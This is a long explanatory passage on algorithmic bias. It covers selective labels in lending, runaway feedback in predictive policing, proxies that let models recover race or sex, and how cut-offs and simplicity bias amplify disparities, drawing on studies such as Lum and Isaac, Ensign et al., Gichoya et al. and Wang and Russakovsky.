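Blattner and Nelson could not measure any of this without knowing how rejected applicants would have behaved. Banks call this problem reject inference, and computer scientists call the general version selective labels. Employers face it because they see job performance only for people they hired, as do parole boards, which can observe reoffending only among prisoners they released.

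Analysts often drop rejected applicants from the data, but this works only if the approved ones resemble them. Suppose 1,000 people with thin credit files apply for loans, and loan officers approve the 200 who make the best impression at interview. Of these, 10 default, or 5%. If 160 of the other 800 would also have defaulted, the true rate among all 1,000 is 17%. The data doesn't record the interviews, so a model trained on the approved loans will learn that thin files carry a 5% risk. A bank that replaces its loan officers with this model could lose money by lending to people the officers would have rejected.

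In that example the error favours people with thin files. An error can also harm them and last indefinitely. If a bank wrongly believes that some applicants are bad risks and lends to none of them, it will never collect the repayments that would prove it wrong. Testing the model on past borrowers won't reveal the mistake either.

Blattner and Nelson got round the problem in two ways. The first relied on other forms of credit, which more than 90% of mortgage applicants had. They looked at whether people later fell 90 days or more behind on credit cards, car loans or credit secured on their homes. Among approved applicants, falling behind on these debts was a good guide to whether they also defaulted on the mortgage.

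The other method relied on the timing of inspections. American regulators periodically check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks become more lenient shortly before a check. If 10 extra loans lead to 3 extra defaults, the default rate among borrowers who only just qualified is 30%. The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who only just qualified should have defaulted noticeably less often than others who only just qualified, but they didn't. So a gap in approvals can arise from poor information even when lenders apply the same standard to everyone.

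Being rejected for a loan also makes another rejection more likely. Someone who doesn't get a mortgage can't build a record of repaying one, so their file stays thin and their score stays noisy. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, meaning that past disadvantage persists through the record it leaves. They describe it as a likely consequence of their findings but did not measure it.

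### Patrols that produce their own evidence

In hiring, lending and parole, decisions determine the data for later decisions, creating a feedback loop. A related loop arises when models train on text that other models wrote. Researchers have studied these loops most closely in policing. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. The patrols find crimes that police would have missed in less patrolled areas, and these crimes go into the records for the next forecast.

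In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process in Oakland, California, with an algorithm published by the developers of PredPol, a commercial system. The algorithm treats crimes rather like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. For each small square of the city,

predicted crime rate = background rate + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

where the sum covers past crimes in that square, t is the time since each one, θ sets how much risk a crime adds and ω sets how quickly that risk fades. The formula contains nothing about race or income. But it counts only recorded crimes, so anything that affects recording affects the forecast.

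Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm Oakland's police records of drug crime. For comparison, they used a national health survey and census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Lum explains in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group) that drug use appeared to be much more widespread than the drug crime in the police records. The algorithm would have sent patrols almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. Isaac (2018) reports in *Human in the Loop* that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

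So far, the algorithm had only reproduced a pattern in the records. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming a 20% chance that patrols would find additional crime in the targeted squares on any given day. The algorithm's confidence that most crime was in those squares kept increasing, although the underlying crime had not changed.

Lum answers several objections to the simulation in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One is that people don't always take drugs where they live, so a map of users' homes is an imperfect map of drug crime. Lum replies that most drug use takes place indoors and about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. More importantly, the feedback result doesn't depend on the map. Even if the records represented crime perfectly at first, they would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts.

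Another objection is that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because the health survey gave them a source independent of the police, which burglary doesn't have. That is a good reason for a demonstration, but it weakens the study as evidence about the product. (Isaac does cite emails in which a PredPol lobbyist included drug crime in a list of offences that the company could predict.)

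### A model of runaway feedback

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model's assumption that police find crime at its true rate wherever they go is generous to them.

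Suppose officers find a crime on 20% of visits to A and 30% of visits to B. B then has 60% of the crime and, on the standard that Ensign and colleagues use, should get 60% of the patrols. Each neighbourhood starts with 10 recorded crimes. To speed things up, let the police make 100 visits in each round, divided in proportion to the records. These are the average results:

| Round | Visits to A | Visits to B | New records in A | New records in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
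|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 44 | 56 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 59% |
| 3 | 41 | 59 | 8.2 | 17.7 | 62% |
| 4 | 38 | 62 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 63% |
| 10 | 31 | 69 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 70% |

B's share passes the correct figure in the third round. It reaches about 84% after 100 rounds and 92% after 1,000, and continues towards 100%.

This happens because B's higher crime rate counts twice. A visit to B is more likely to produce a record, and the extra records then lead to more visits to B. If B has a share x of the records, new ones arrive in proportion to 0.3x in B and 0.2(1 − x) in A. These proportions match the existing shares only if one neighbourhood has all the records. The same is true for any two unequal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the difference is as small as 10% versus 11%,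 or smaller.

When two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, patrols don't inevitably concentrate in one of them, but they don't reliably settle at an even split either. The long-run split is random, and the starting records determine the odds. If each neighbourhood starts with one recorded crime, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If one starts with nine and the other with three, the first will on average keep 75% of the patrols, although the neighbourhoods are identical. Past over-policing can therefore persist indefinitely without growing.

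Including crimes that residents report partly corrects this problem, because those reports arrive no matter where the officer is. In the example above, giving reported and discovered crimes equal weight makes B's share settle at about 65% instead of 100%. Ensign and colleagues also used estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, where the busier area's correct share of patrols was 56.7%. With discovered crimes alone, its share went to 100%, but with equal weighting their formula gives about 60%. How severe the problem is therefore depends heavily on how much of the data comes from patrols.

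This reassurance assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Policing affects these reports too, though less directly than it affects arrests. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. He also cites research on Milwaukee, where residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

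To correct for this, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the software should ignore a random 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. In the fourth round of the example, 38% of visits went to A and 62% to B. Keeping 62% of A's 7.7 new records and 38% of B's 18.5 leaves about 4.7 and 7.1, which is the correct 40:60 split. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

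A police department could do this without changing the software, because it only has to filter the data going in. In simulations of PredPol with the Oakland data, the filtered version fluctuated around the correct split, while the ordinary version did not settle there. But the filter corrects only for where officers go. If officers also record a larger share of the crime they encounter in one neighbourhood than in the other, the filtered data will still be wrong.

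### Evidence from deployed systems

Recorded crime can change sharply when police change their priorities, with or without an algorithm. Isaac describes how New York began strictly enforcing laws against minor offences in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in black and Latino neighbourhoods. The housing police went from no such arrests to 3,769. A model trained on those records would have learned much more about enforcement than about where people smoked marijuana.

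The best direct evidence on predictive policing comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. There were roughly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analyst's, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions, and in the third they were lower in the algorithm's areas (8.5% against 14.9%).

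Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the original 2015 report of the trial. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* notes that several of that report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

Isaac, who had a different stake because he co-wrote the Oakland simulation, reanalysed the arrests and reached the opposite conclusion. He divided each group's arrests in the target areas by its population and found that the rate rose significantly on the algorithm's days for black residents, but not for white or Latino residents. In one division the black arrest rate tripled.

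This reanalysis is weaker than it looks. Dividing by population can't change how much a group's arrests rose, because the same people live in a division on both kinds of day. It does change the statistical test, because expressing arrests per 100,000 residents makes a few arrests in a small population look like many. Black people made up only 3.4% of the division where their arrest rate tripled.

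Isaac's other criticisms are stronger. The trial's algorithm targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, but Brantingham and colleagues counted arrests for every kind of offence, most of them unrelated to those crimes. And failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove there was none.

Neither analysis tests for a feedback loop. A loop builds up over months as new records accumulate, but the trial switched between the algorithm and the analyst from day to day, so both kinds of day shared the same history. The trial also lacked a necessary part of the loop, because the algorithm learned from property crimes that victims reported. It increased arrests in the places it chose, but those extra arrests would not have fed directly into its next forecast. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion accordingly, and say that pessimism may be warranted if a system learns from arrests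 or from offences that police have discretion to pursue.

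## How a model recovers a group trait that was removed from the data

The policing algorithm in the Oakland simulation had no information about race, but it would still have targeted black residents more than white ones, because in a segregated city a person's location reveals a lot about their race. A feature or combination of features that reveals a group attribute is called a proxy.

Deleting the column that records race or sex usually leaves the same information in the data, because other features contain a redundant encoding of the trait. Names on CVs reveal gender, for example, and browsing history can too. Ceccon and colleagues raise this standard objection to what researchers call fairness through unawareness, the attempt to fix a discriminatory model by deleting the column.

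### Deleting the group and keeping the postcode

Suppose the company in the hiring example deletes group membership from its records but keeps each applicant's postcode. Of the 1,000 applicants from P, 90% live in the north, and of the 1,000 from Q, 90% live in the south. The managers ignored postcodes, so they hired 60% of P and 40% of Q in each region.

| Region | Applicants from P | Applicants from Q | Hired | Score the model learns |
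|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 540 + 40 = 580 | 0.58 |
| South | 100 | 900 | 60 + 360 = 420 | 0.42 |

The average score is now 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.564 in P and 0.436 in Q. Deleting the group trait has reduced the gap from 20 points to 12.8. It has also moved some of the harm, because the 100 members of P who live in the south now score 0.42 and the 100 members of Q who live in the north now score 0.58.

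The model learns to use postcode because doing so lowers the loss. Without any features, it can do no better than give everyone a score of 0.5, for a total loss of 500. Postcode brings this down to 487.2, and group membership would have brought it down to 480. Postcode is unrelated to ability here and helps only because the managers favoured P and most of P lives in the north. If the label recorded who could do the job, and half of each group could, both regions would get a score of 0.5 and keeping the postcode would do no harm. Consistent with this, Ceccon and colleagues found in their experiments that proxies do the most damage when combined with label bias.

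Proxies can also add up. If a share a of each group lives in its own region, the gap that survives is

gap in scores = (2a − 1)² × gap in labels

At 90% this gives 0.64 × 20, or 12.8 points. At 70% it gives only 3.2 points. But if the records contain ten features that each match a person's group 70% of the time and are otherwise unrelated to each other, a model that combines them produces a gap of 14.6 points, which is wider than the gap from the postcode. A developer who checked the features one at a time would find only weak proxies, and might reasonably decide that none of them matters. Flexible credit models can combine features in this way to infer race, although that doesn't show how much accuracy they gain from it.

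### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon encountered proxies in a recruiting tool it began developing in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, says that the company built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool rated each candidate from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men.

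By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool's ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to treat these terms neutrally, but the models could still discriminate in other ways. One of Dastin's sources said the technology favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". A developer might think of deleting "women's", but is unlikely to identify "executed" as a sign of sex among 50,000 terms.

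The case is a good illustration but limited as evidence. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, gave no measurements of the effect, and didn't specify which label the models learned to predict. The usual explanation, that the tool was biased because most applicants were men, depends on that label. If the label was whether Amazon hired the person, and Amazon had hired men and women at the same rate, a male majority would not have made the word "women's" count against anyone. If the tool looked for people who resembled past applicants, the male majority could have caused the bias directly.

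Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon closed the project when its results seemed almost random. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Race in medical images

A person reading a CV can see the word "women's", but radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and most had assumed that race played no part in reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues tested this assumption by training neural networks, models that pass an image through many layers of simple calculations, to predict patients' self-reported race.

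The networks were very accurate on chest X-rays. When trained on one collection and tested on another, they had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5. They also did well on other kinds of images, with an AUC of 0.81 for mammograms and 0.87 or more for chest CT scans.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the source of the information, but none of the obvious explanations came close to accounting for the networks' accuracy. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which show bone, barely changed the networks' accuracy. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to match the accuracy of the whole. The networks could also predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on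 the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

Race is very hard to delete from an image because the information that reveals it isn't in any one place. Even removing an obvious proxy such as skin colour may not help. Photographs of the retina contain information about pigment, but *Not Color Blind* (2021) reports that AI could also predict race from black-and-white maps of the blood vessels in babies' eyes.

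Later research has found part of the explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* whether the information about race lies in the brightness of the pixels rather than the structure of the body. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey is enough to identify race, and that technical choices such as the angle of the X-ray also contribute.

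Models recognise race better in some kinds of image than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were much less accurate for race and did not carry over well to other institutions. The paper attributes any success in predicting race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

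### Whether recognising race leads to unequal diagnosis

If a model can be trained to recognise race from an image, the image contains that information, but a model trained to diagnose disease doesn't necessarily use it. Gichoya and colleagues thought that diagnostic models appeared to do so, but they based this on disparities reported in earlier studies and did not test it themselves. One of these studies, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that X-ray models declared ill patients healthy, an error called underdiagnosis, more often when the patients were black.

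Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a link between how much a model learns about a group attribute and its gap in underdiagnosis between groups. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the group attribute, the training method and its settings. To measure how much each model had learned about the attribute, they froze the part that turns an image into features and trained a new final layer to predict the attribute from those features. They then compared how well this layer predicted the attribute with the model's underdiagnosis gap.

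Models whose features revealed more about patients' age or race had wider gaps between groups. The correlation (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for age when the task was to identify healthy patients, and 0.71 for race when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these strong correlations don't prove the models used the information. The same training choices could make a model both better at encoding race and worse at treating groups equally.

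Other results suggest that diagnostic models make little use of race. Sutariya and Petersen summarise work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. Networks that had learned to rely on race for diagnosis should have encoded it more strongly. Glocker's group also found that differences in underdiagnosis tended to disappear once the researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases. In Sutariya and Petersen's own experiments, the features of a diagnostic network predicted race with an AUC of about 0.64, which is better than guessing but far below the 0.96 or more that Gichoya and colleagues got from networks trained to predict it.

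The largest recent comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), complicates both accounts. It tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals and distinguished two problems. A model may rank patients within a group poorly, which lowers the group's AUC. It may also score the whole group higher or lower, which leaves the group's AUC unchanged but gives the group different error rates at a shared cut-off.

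Within each hospital, none of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between races. But the false alarm rate differed significantly between races in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. In the median model, the race with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 X-rays than the race with the fewest at the first hospital, and 6 more at the second. The models may still have ranked patients of some races less accurately than others, because the typical AUC difference at the first hospital was 0.06 and the test could reliably detect only differences above about 0.08.

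A model could produce this pattern by recovering race from the image and adjusting for how common a disease is in each group, much as the hiring model gives everyone in the north a higher score. Differences in patients' ages or in how the hospital took the X-rays could also produce it. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital, X-rayed from the same direction. The difference in false alarms remained significant in 88 of the 117 models, so age and X-ray direction don't fully explain it. They did not test whether race recognition explains the difference.

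Training further networks on racially balanced data, or on medical reports with words about race, sex and age removed, made little difference to the gap. A network with random, untrained parameters had a gap of about the same size when a diagnostic formula was fitted to its output. So the gap doesn't seem to depend on what a network learned about race in its initial training. Race could still be a cause, because an untrained network's output also depends on the image, and pixel brightness may be enough to reveal race.

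### What removing proxies costs

Developers could also try to remove the proxies that carry a group trait into a model. In the hiring example, removing postcodes eliminates the gap because everyone then gets 0.5. In practice, most proxies also carry other useful information. If people who live near the office stay in the job longer, deleting the postcode removes this legitimate information along with the bias.

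Sutariya and Petersen tested two simple ways to remove proxies from X-rays. They cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs, or masked everything outside the lungs. They trained the models on X-rays from the Boston collection and tested them there and on a collection from Stanford. These are the results for Stanford:

| Images | AUC for predicting race | AUC for diagnosis | Average gap between races in diagnosis AUC |
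|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Masking removed the most information about race and reduced accuracy the most, but did not narrow the gap. Cropping barely reduced accuracy and narrowed the gap slightly. But on the Boston X-rays, cropping did not reduce the models' ability to predict race, and the gap was slightly wider than with the original images. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can be effective, but the evidence comes from only one of the two hospitals.

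Combinations of features that reveal a person's group are harder to remove than single features. Suppose that in each of two groups, P and Q, half the people live in the north and half in the south, and half went to a college and half to a university. Neither feature alone reveals anyone's group. But if the northerners in P all went to college and the southerners to university, and the reverse was true in Q, the two features together identify everyone's group exactly. A weighted sum of the two features is too rigid to exploit this pattern, but a more flexible formula can.

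In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) ran into this difficulty with real data. They altered the numbers in chest X-ray embeddings using a technique designed to stop any weighted sum from predicting sex, race or age. In embeddings from a radiology model called RAD-DINO, the AUC of a weighted sum for predicting sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683. But a small neural network could still predict sex from the altered numbers with an AUC of 0.994, almost as well as before. Its AUC for race fell further, from 0.804 to 0.666. A developer who checked only with weighted sums would have thought the technique removed much more than it did.

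Even so, this partial removal narrowed some gaps in underdiagnosis, and it lowered AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. With embeddings from another model, BiomedCLIP, the gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 points to 5.4. With RAD-DINO it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. The gap between black and white patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4 with BiomedCLIP, but with so few training runs this could be chance, and with RAD-DINO it hardly changed. The evidence that encoded traits cause unequal diagnosis is therefore stronger for age than for race, since removing some of the information about age reduced the gap in both sets of embeddings.

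Yang and colleagues tried removing group information during training. In one of their methods, a second model predicts a patient's group from the first model's features, and training penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. These methods could close the gap while keeping a similar AUC.

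When identifying healthy patients, models with more equal error rates had wider differences in calibration between groups, as the mathematical conflict between the two measures would suggest. The improvements also didn't reliably carry over to X-rays from other places. Yang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and group attribute, and in five of them the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. However, choosing the models whose features revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the models with the smallest gaps in Boston. This supports removing proxies, though doing so doesn't guarantee equal results in any particular hospital.

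### When including the group attribute helps

Deleting a group attribute can make a disparity harder to remove. Suppose the company trains its hiring model on both group membership and postcode. The managers' decisions depended on group alone, so the model learns to score members of P 0.6 and members of Q 0.4 in both regions and gives no weight to postcode. The company can then score each new applicant twice, once as a member of P and once as a member of Q, and take the average. Everyone gets 0.5 and the gap is zero. If the company had deleted group membership before training, the model would have learned part of the managers' preference through postcode, leaving a gap of 12.8 points. The company needs group membership in the training data for this method, but it doesn't have to ask new applicants for it.

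Averaging over the groups works this well only because the example assumes that the groups are equally qualified and that the managers' bias depended on group alone. If the managers had also looked down on southerners from either group, the model would learn that bias too, and averaging wouldn't remove it. And if a difference between groups is real, averaging makes the predictions worse for both. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model that ignored sex would leave out one of the main causes of risk. They argue that a model should rely on a trait as much as the trait actually affects the outcome. This is hard to do for race, because race may affect health through income and living conditions, and these effects vary from place to place.

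The attribute can also be used to set a different cut-off for each group. Lotfinia and colleagues report that, among patients under 40 at one hospital, the median model detected a condition in 50 of 100 X-rays that showed it for Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 for white patients. It also raised fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients, 13 per 100 compared with 28. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a similar trade-off between the two kinds of error in a model that uses both images and text. A lower cut-off for Hispanic patients would catch more of their illnesses and cause more false alarms, bringing both rates closer to those for white patients without retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest looking at the cut-off first, but they did not test separate cut-offs.

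Including the attribute doesn't always help. It couldn't make up for the thin credit files that Blattner and Nelson studied. Yang and colleagues also warn that forcing error rates to be equal can lower performance for every group. In some fields, the law limits how developers can use the attribute. American lenders, for example, may not use race to decide who gets credit.

People who oppose using race in predictions can still support recording it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include patients' self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can check how models perform for each group. If the hiring company had never recorded who belonged to P and Q, it could not have used group membership directly, but it also could not have calculated the 12.8-point gap that the postcode left.

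## How predictions become more unequal than the data

The hiring model that used postcodes gave P and Q average scores that were 12.8 points apart, a narrower gap than the 20 points in the managers' decisions. But a company has to turn each score, such as 58%, into a yes or a no, usually with a cut-off, and that step can make the gap much wider than it was in the data.

### What a cut-off does

Suppose the company hires everyone who scores above 0.5. Every northerner scores 0.58 and every southerner scores 0.42, so it hires every northerner and no southerners. Those hired are 900 members of P and 100 members of Q, or 90% of P and 10% of Q. The managers also hired 1,000 people, but the gap between the two groups' hiring rates was 20 points under the managers and is now 80.

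No other rule based on postcode agrees with the managers more often than the cut-off. If the company hires a random share q of the northerners, it will match the managers' decision for 0.58q + 0.42(1 − q) of them. This simplifies to 0.42 + 0.16q, which is highest when q is 1. If it hires a random share q of the southerners, it will match the decision for 0.58 − 0.16q of them, which is highest when q is 0. The table compares the cut-off with two kinds of lottery.

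| Rule | Hired from P | Hired from Q | Gap | Agreement with the managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone who scores above 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 58.0% |
| Give each applicant a chance equal to their score | 56.4% | 43.6% | 12.8 points | 51.3% |
| Give everyone a 50% chance | 50% | 50% | None | 50.0% |

The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no prediction. If 58% of people with certain features had the positive outcome, predicting "yes" for all of them is right 58% of the time, and changing some of those predictions to "no" would add mistakes on average. Training that aims for the fewest mistakes therefore leads a model to predict the more common outcome for everyone with the same features. Choosing a cut-off by its accuracy on past labels has the same effect, as does the 0.5 cut-off that many developers use by default.

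*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A company has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, and its model's only input is each applicant's sex. The model scores every man 0.51 and every woman 0.49, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the company hires every man and no women. The paper attributes 2 percentage points of the resulting 100-point gap to past decisions and the other 98 to the cut-off.

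A cut-off can add more inequality when the model is less certain. Rounding a score of 0.58 up to 1 changes it by 0.42, but rounding 0.98 up changes it by only 0.02. If the features predicted the managers' decisions almost perfectly, most scores would be close to 0 or 1 and the cut-off would change little. The risk is greatest when the features are poor predictors of the outcome but are still related to group membership, as postcodes are here.

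A cut-off can also narrow a gap. If past managers had hired 90% of P and 60% of Q, a model that used only group membership would score both groups above the 0.5 cut-off. The company would hire everyone, and the 30-point gap would disappear.

Amplification doesn't require a flexible model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found it in real records using logistic regression, a rigid formula that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. They trained the model to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as high risk. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the original ratings, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

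They argue that a model trained for accuracy on a biased label will treat traits associated with being black as signs of high risk. This explains how the disparity gets into the model, but not why it grows. The cut-off could explain the growth, although they did not test its effect separately. They expect most decision-making models trained on biased labels to behave this way, but that conclusion is too broad because a cut-off can also narrow a gap.

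### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure of this effect in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They trained a model to identify what a person in a photograph was doing and whether that person was a man or a woman. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, but only 16% in the model's predictions for new pictures. Across 212 activities, the share of whichever sex was more common in the training pictures was an average of 5 percentage points higher in the predictions.

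For pictures with a given label, such as "cooking", their measure is the majority sex's share in the predictions minus its share in the training labels. In the hiring example, P's share of the people hired rises from 60% to 90%, so the measure is 0.3.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in this measure, including that it goes wrong when the groups differ in size. In the COCO image collection, about 71% of the pictures showed men, but only 56% of the pictures with ovens did, so ovens were associated with women. Because 56% is more than half, the measure treated them as associated with men. When the model predicted even fewer men with ovens, which strengthened the association with women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias of 0.10.

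It also combines two different errors, predicting an object because of the person's gender and predicting the gender because of the object. Men appeared in 70% of the pictures labelled as containing a keyboard, and in 83% of those where the model predicted one. The share rose because the model labelled people as men too often when a picture contained a keyboard, even though it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. A developer who tried to fix the keyboard detector would have been working on the wrong part of the system.

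Wang and Russakovsky's own measure separates the two directions. For the influence of group membership on the predicted outcome, which they write as A → T, it is

amplification = 1 / (|A| × |T|) × Σ [yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ)]

A is the set of groups and T is the set of outcomes, so |A| × |T| is the number of group-outcome pairs, and Σ sums over all of them. For each pair, Δ is the share of the group that the model predicts will have the outcome, minus the share that has it in the labels. The value of y is 1 if the labels link the group with the outcome more often than chance would, and 0 otherwise. This sets the sign so that a change counts as positive when it strengthens the existing pattern.

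The hiring example has two groups and one outcome, being hired, which makes two pairs. For P, Δ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The managers favoured P, so y is 1 and the term is 0.3. For Q, Δ is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, but y is 0, which reverses the sign, so the term is also 0.3. The terms add up to 0.6, and dividing by the two pairs gives an amplification of 0.3. The lottery based on scores has an amplification of −0.036, because it slightly weakens the managers' preference.

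To check that amplification can change differently in each direction, Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in the COCO pictures and retrained the model. With less of each person visible, their sex should have had less influence on which objects the model predicted, and amplification in that direction fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051. But the model now relied more on the surrounding objects to predict people's sex, so amplification in the opposite direction rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The older measure, which combines the two directions, rose from 0.010 to 0.019 and so did not show that amplification had fallen in one of them.

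They also showed how much a cut-off can matter. The original COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cut-off so that these shares matched reduced amplification on the older measure from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate correction reduced it only to 0.021. At least by that measure, much of the apparent learned stereotyping was a general tendency to predict "man" too often.

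Small differences in amplification between models may be due to chance. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each, changing only the random starting point between runs. The networks' ranking on accuracy was stable, but their amplification varied so much between runs that the results overlapped. Of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no margin of error for such results.

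Researchers have since adapted the idea to recommender systems, image captions and image generators. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) compares the measures and notes that one, designed to cover several group attributes at once, can't distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease.

### Learning the easy patterns first

Amplification can also begin during training, before anyone applies a cut-off. Training lowers a neural network's loss in small steps. Learning a simple pattern that fits many examples lowers the loss quickly, so networks tend to learn such patterns before more complicated ones.

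In controlled experiments, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that models amplified disparities in their training data mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the outcome. In a photograph, for example, it may be easy to see that someone is a woman but hard to see whether the object in her hand is a spatula. If most cooks in the training data are women, the network can reduce its loss by using a person's sex as a clue to what they are doing. It will then predict cooking too often for women and too rarely for men.

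The preference for easy patterns can harm a group even if the labels contain no disparity at all. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied what happens when one group's cases are simply harder to learn. They first trained a separate model for each group and measured the gap in accuracy between them. This shows how much harder one group is when the groups don't compete for the model's attention. They then trained one shared model on both groups and measured the gap again. Their amplification factor is

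k = gap in accuracy under the shared model / gap in accuracy under separate models

If k is above 1, sharing a model has widened the accuracy gap. Wang and Russakovsky's measure of bias amplification compares how often each group gets a particular prediction with the labels, whereas k compares the accuracy of the shared model with that of separate models.

For a controlled test, Bell and Sagun built two artificial groups from CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures. The task was to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. They merged these into a single yes-or-no task, with the same number of pictures from each group and no link between group and label. A standard network called ResNet-18 learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified all the training pictures correctly, but on new pictures it was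 still less accurate for the hard group, and the gap was wider than when a separate model was trained on each group.

Across 30 tasks of this kind, k was 1.19 (± 0.12) for ResNet-18, so if separate models had a gap of 10 points, a shared model would have a gap of roughly 12. For LeNet, a much simpler network, k was 0.84 (± 0.04), so sharing narrowed the gap. This may not be an advantage, because the simpler networks were inaccurate overall, and Bell and Sagun suggest that they may just have done badly on every group.

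Next they trained ResNet-18 to place photographs of faces into nine age ranges, using racial groups of equal size with the same mix of ages. The shared model was less accurate on faces labelled as black than on those of most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than separate models would have produced. For faces labelled as white, the gaps with other groups were smaller than with separate models.

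A third experiment used photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes. Again, sharing a model mostly widened the gap between the poorest quarter of homes and the rest. This result is less clear because the mix of objects differed between income groups and the network had already been trained on another collection of pictures.

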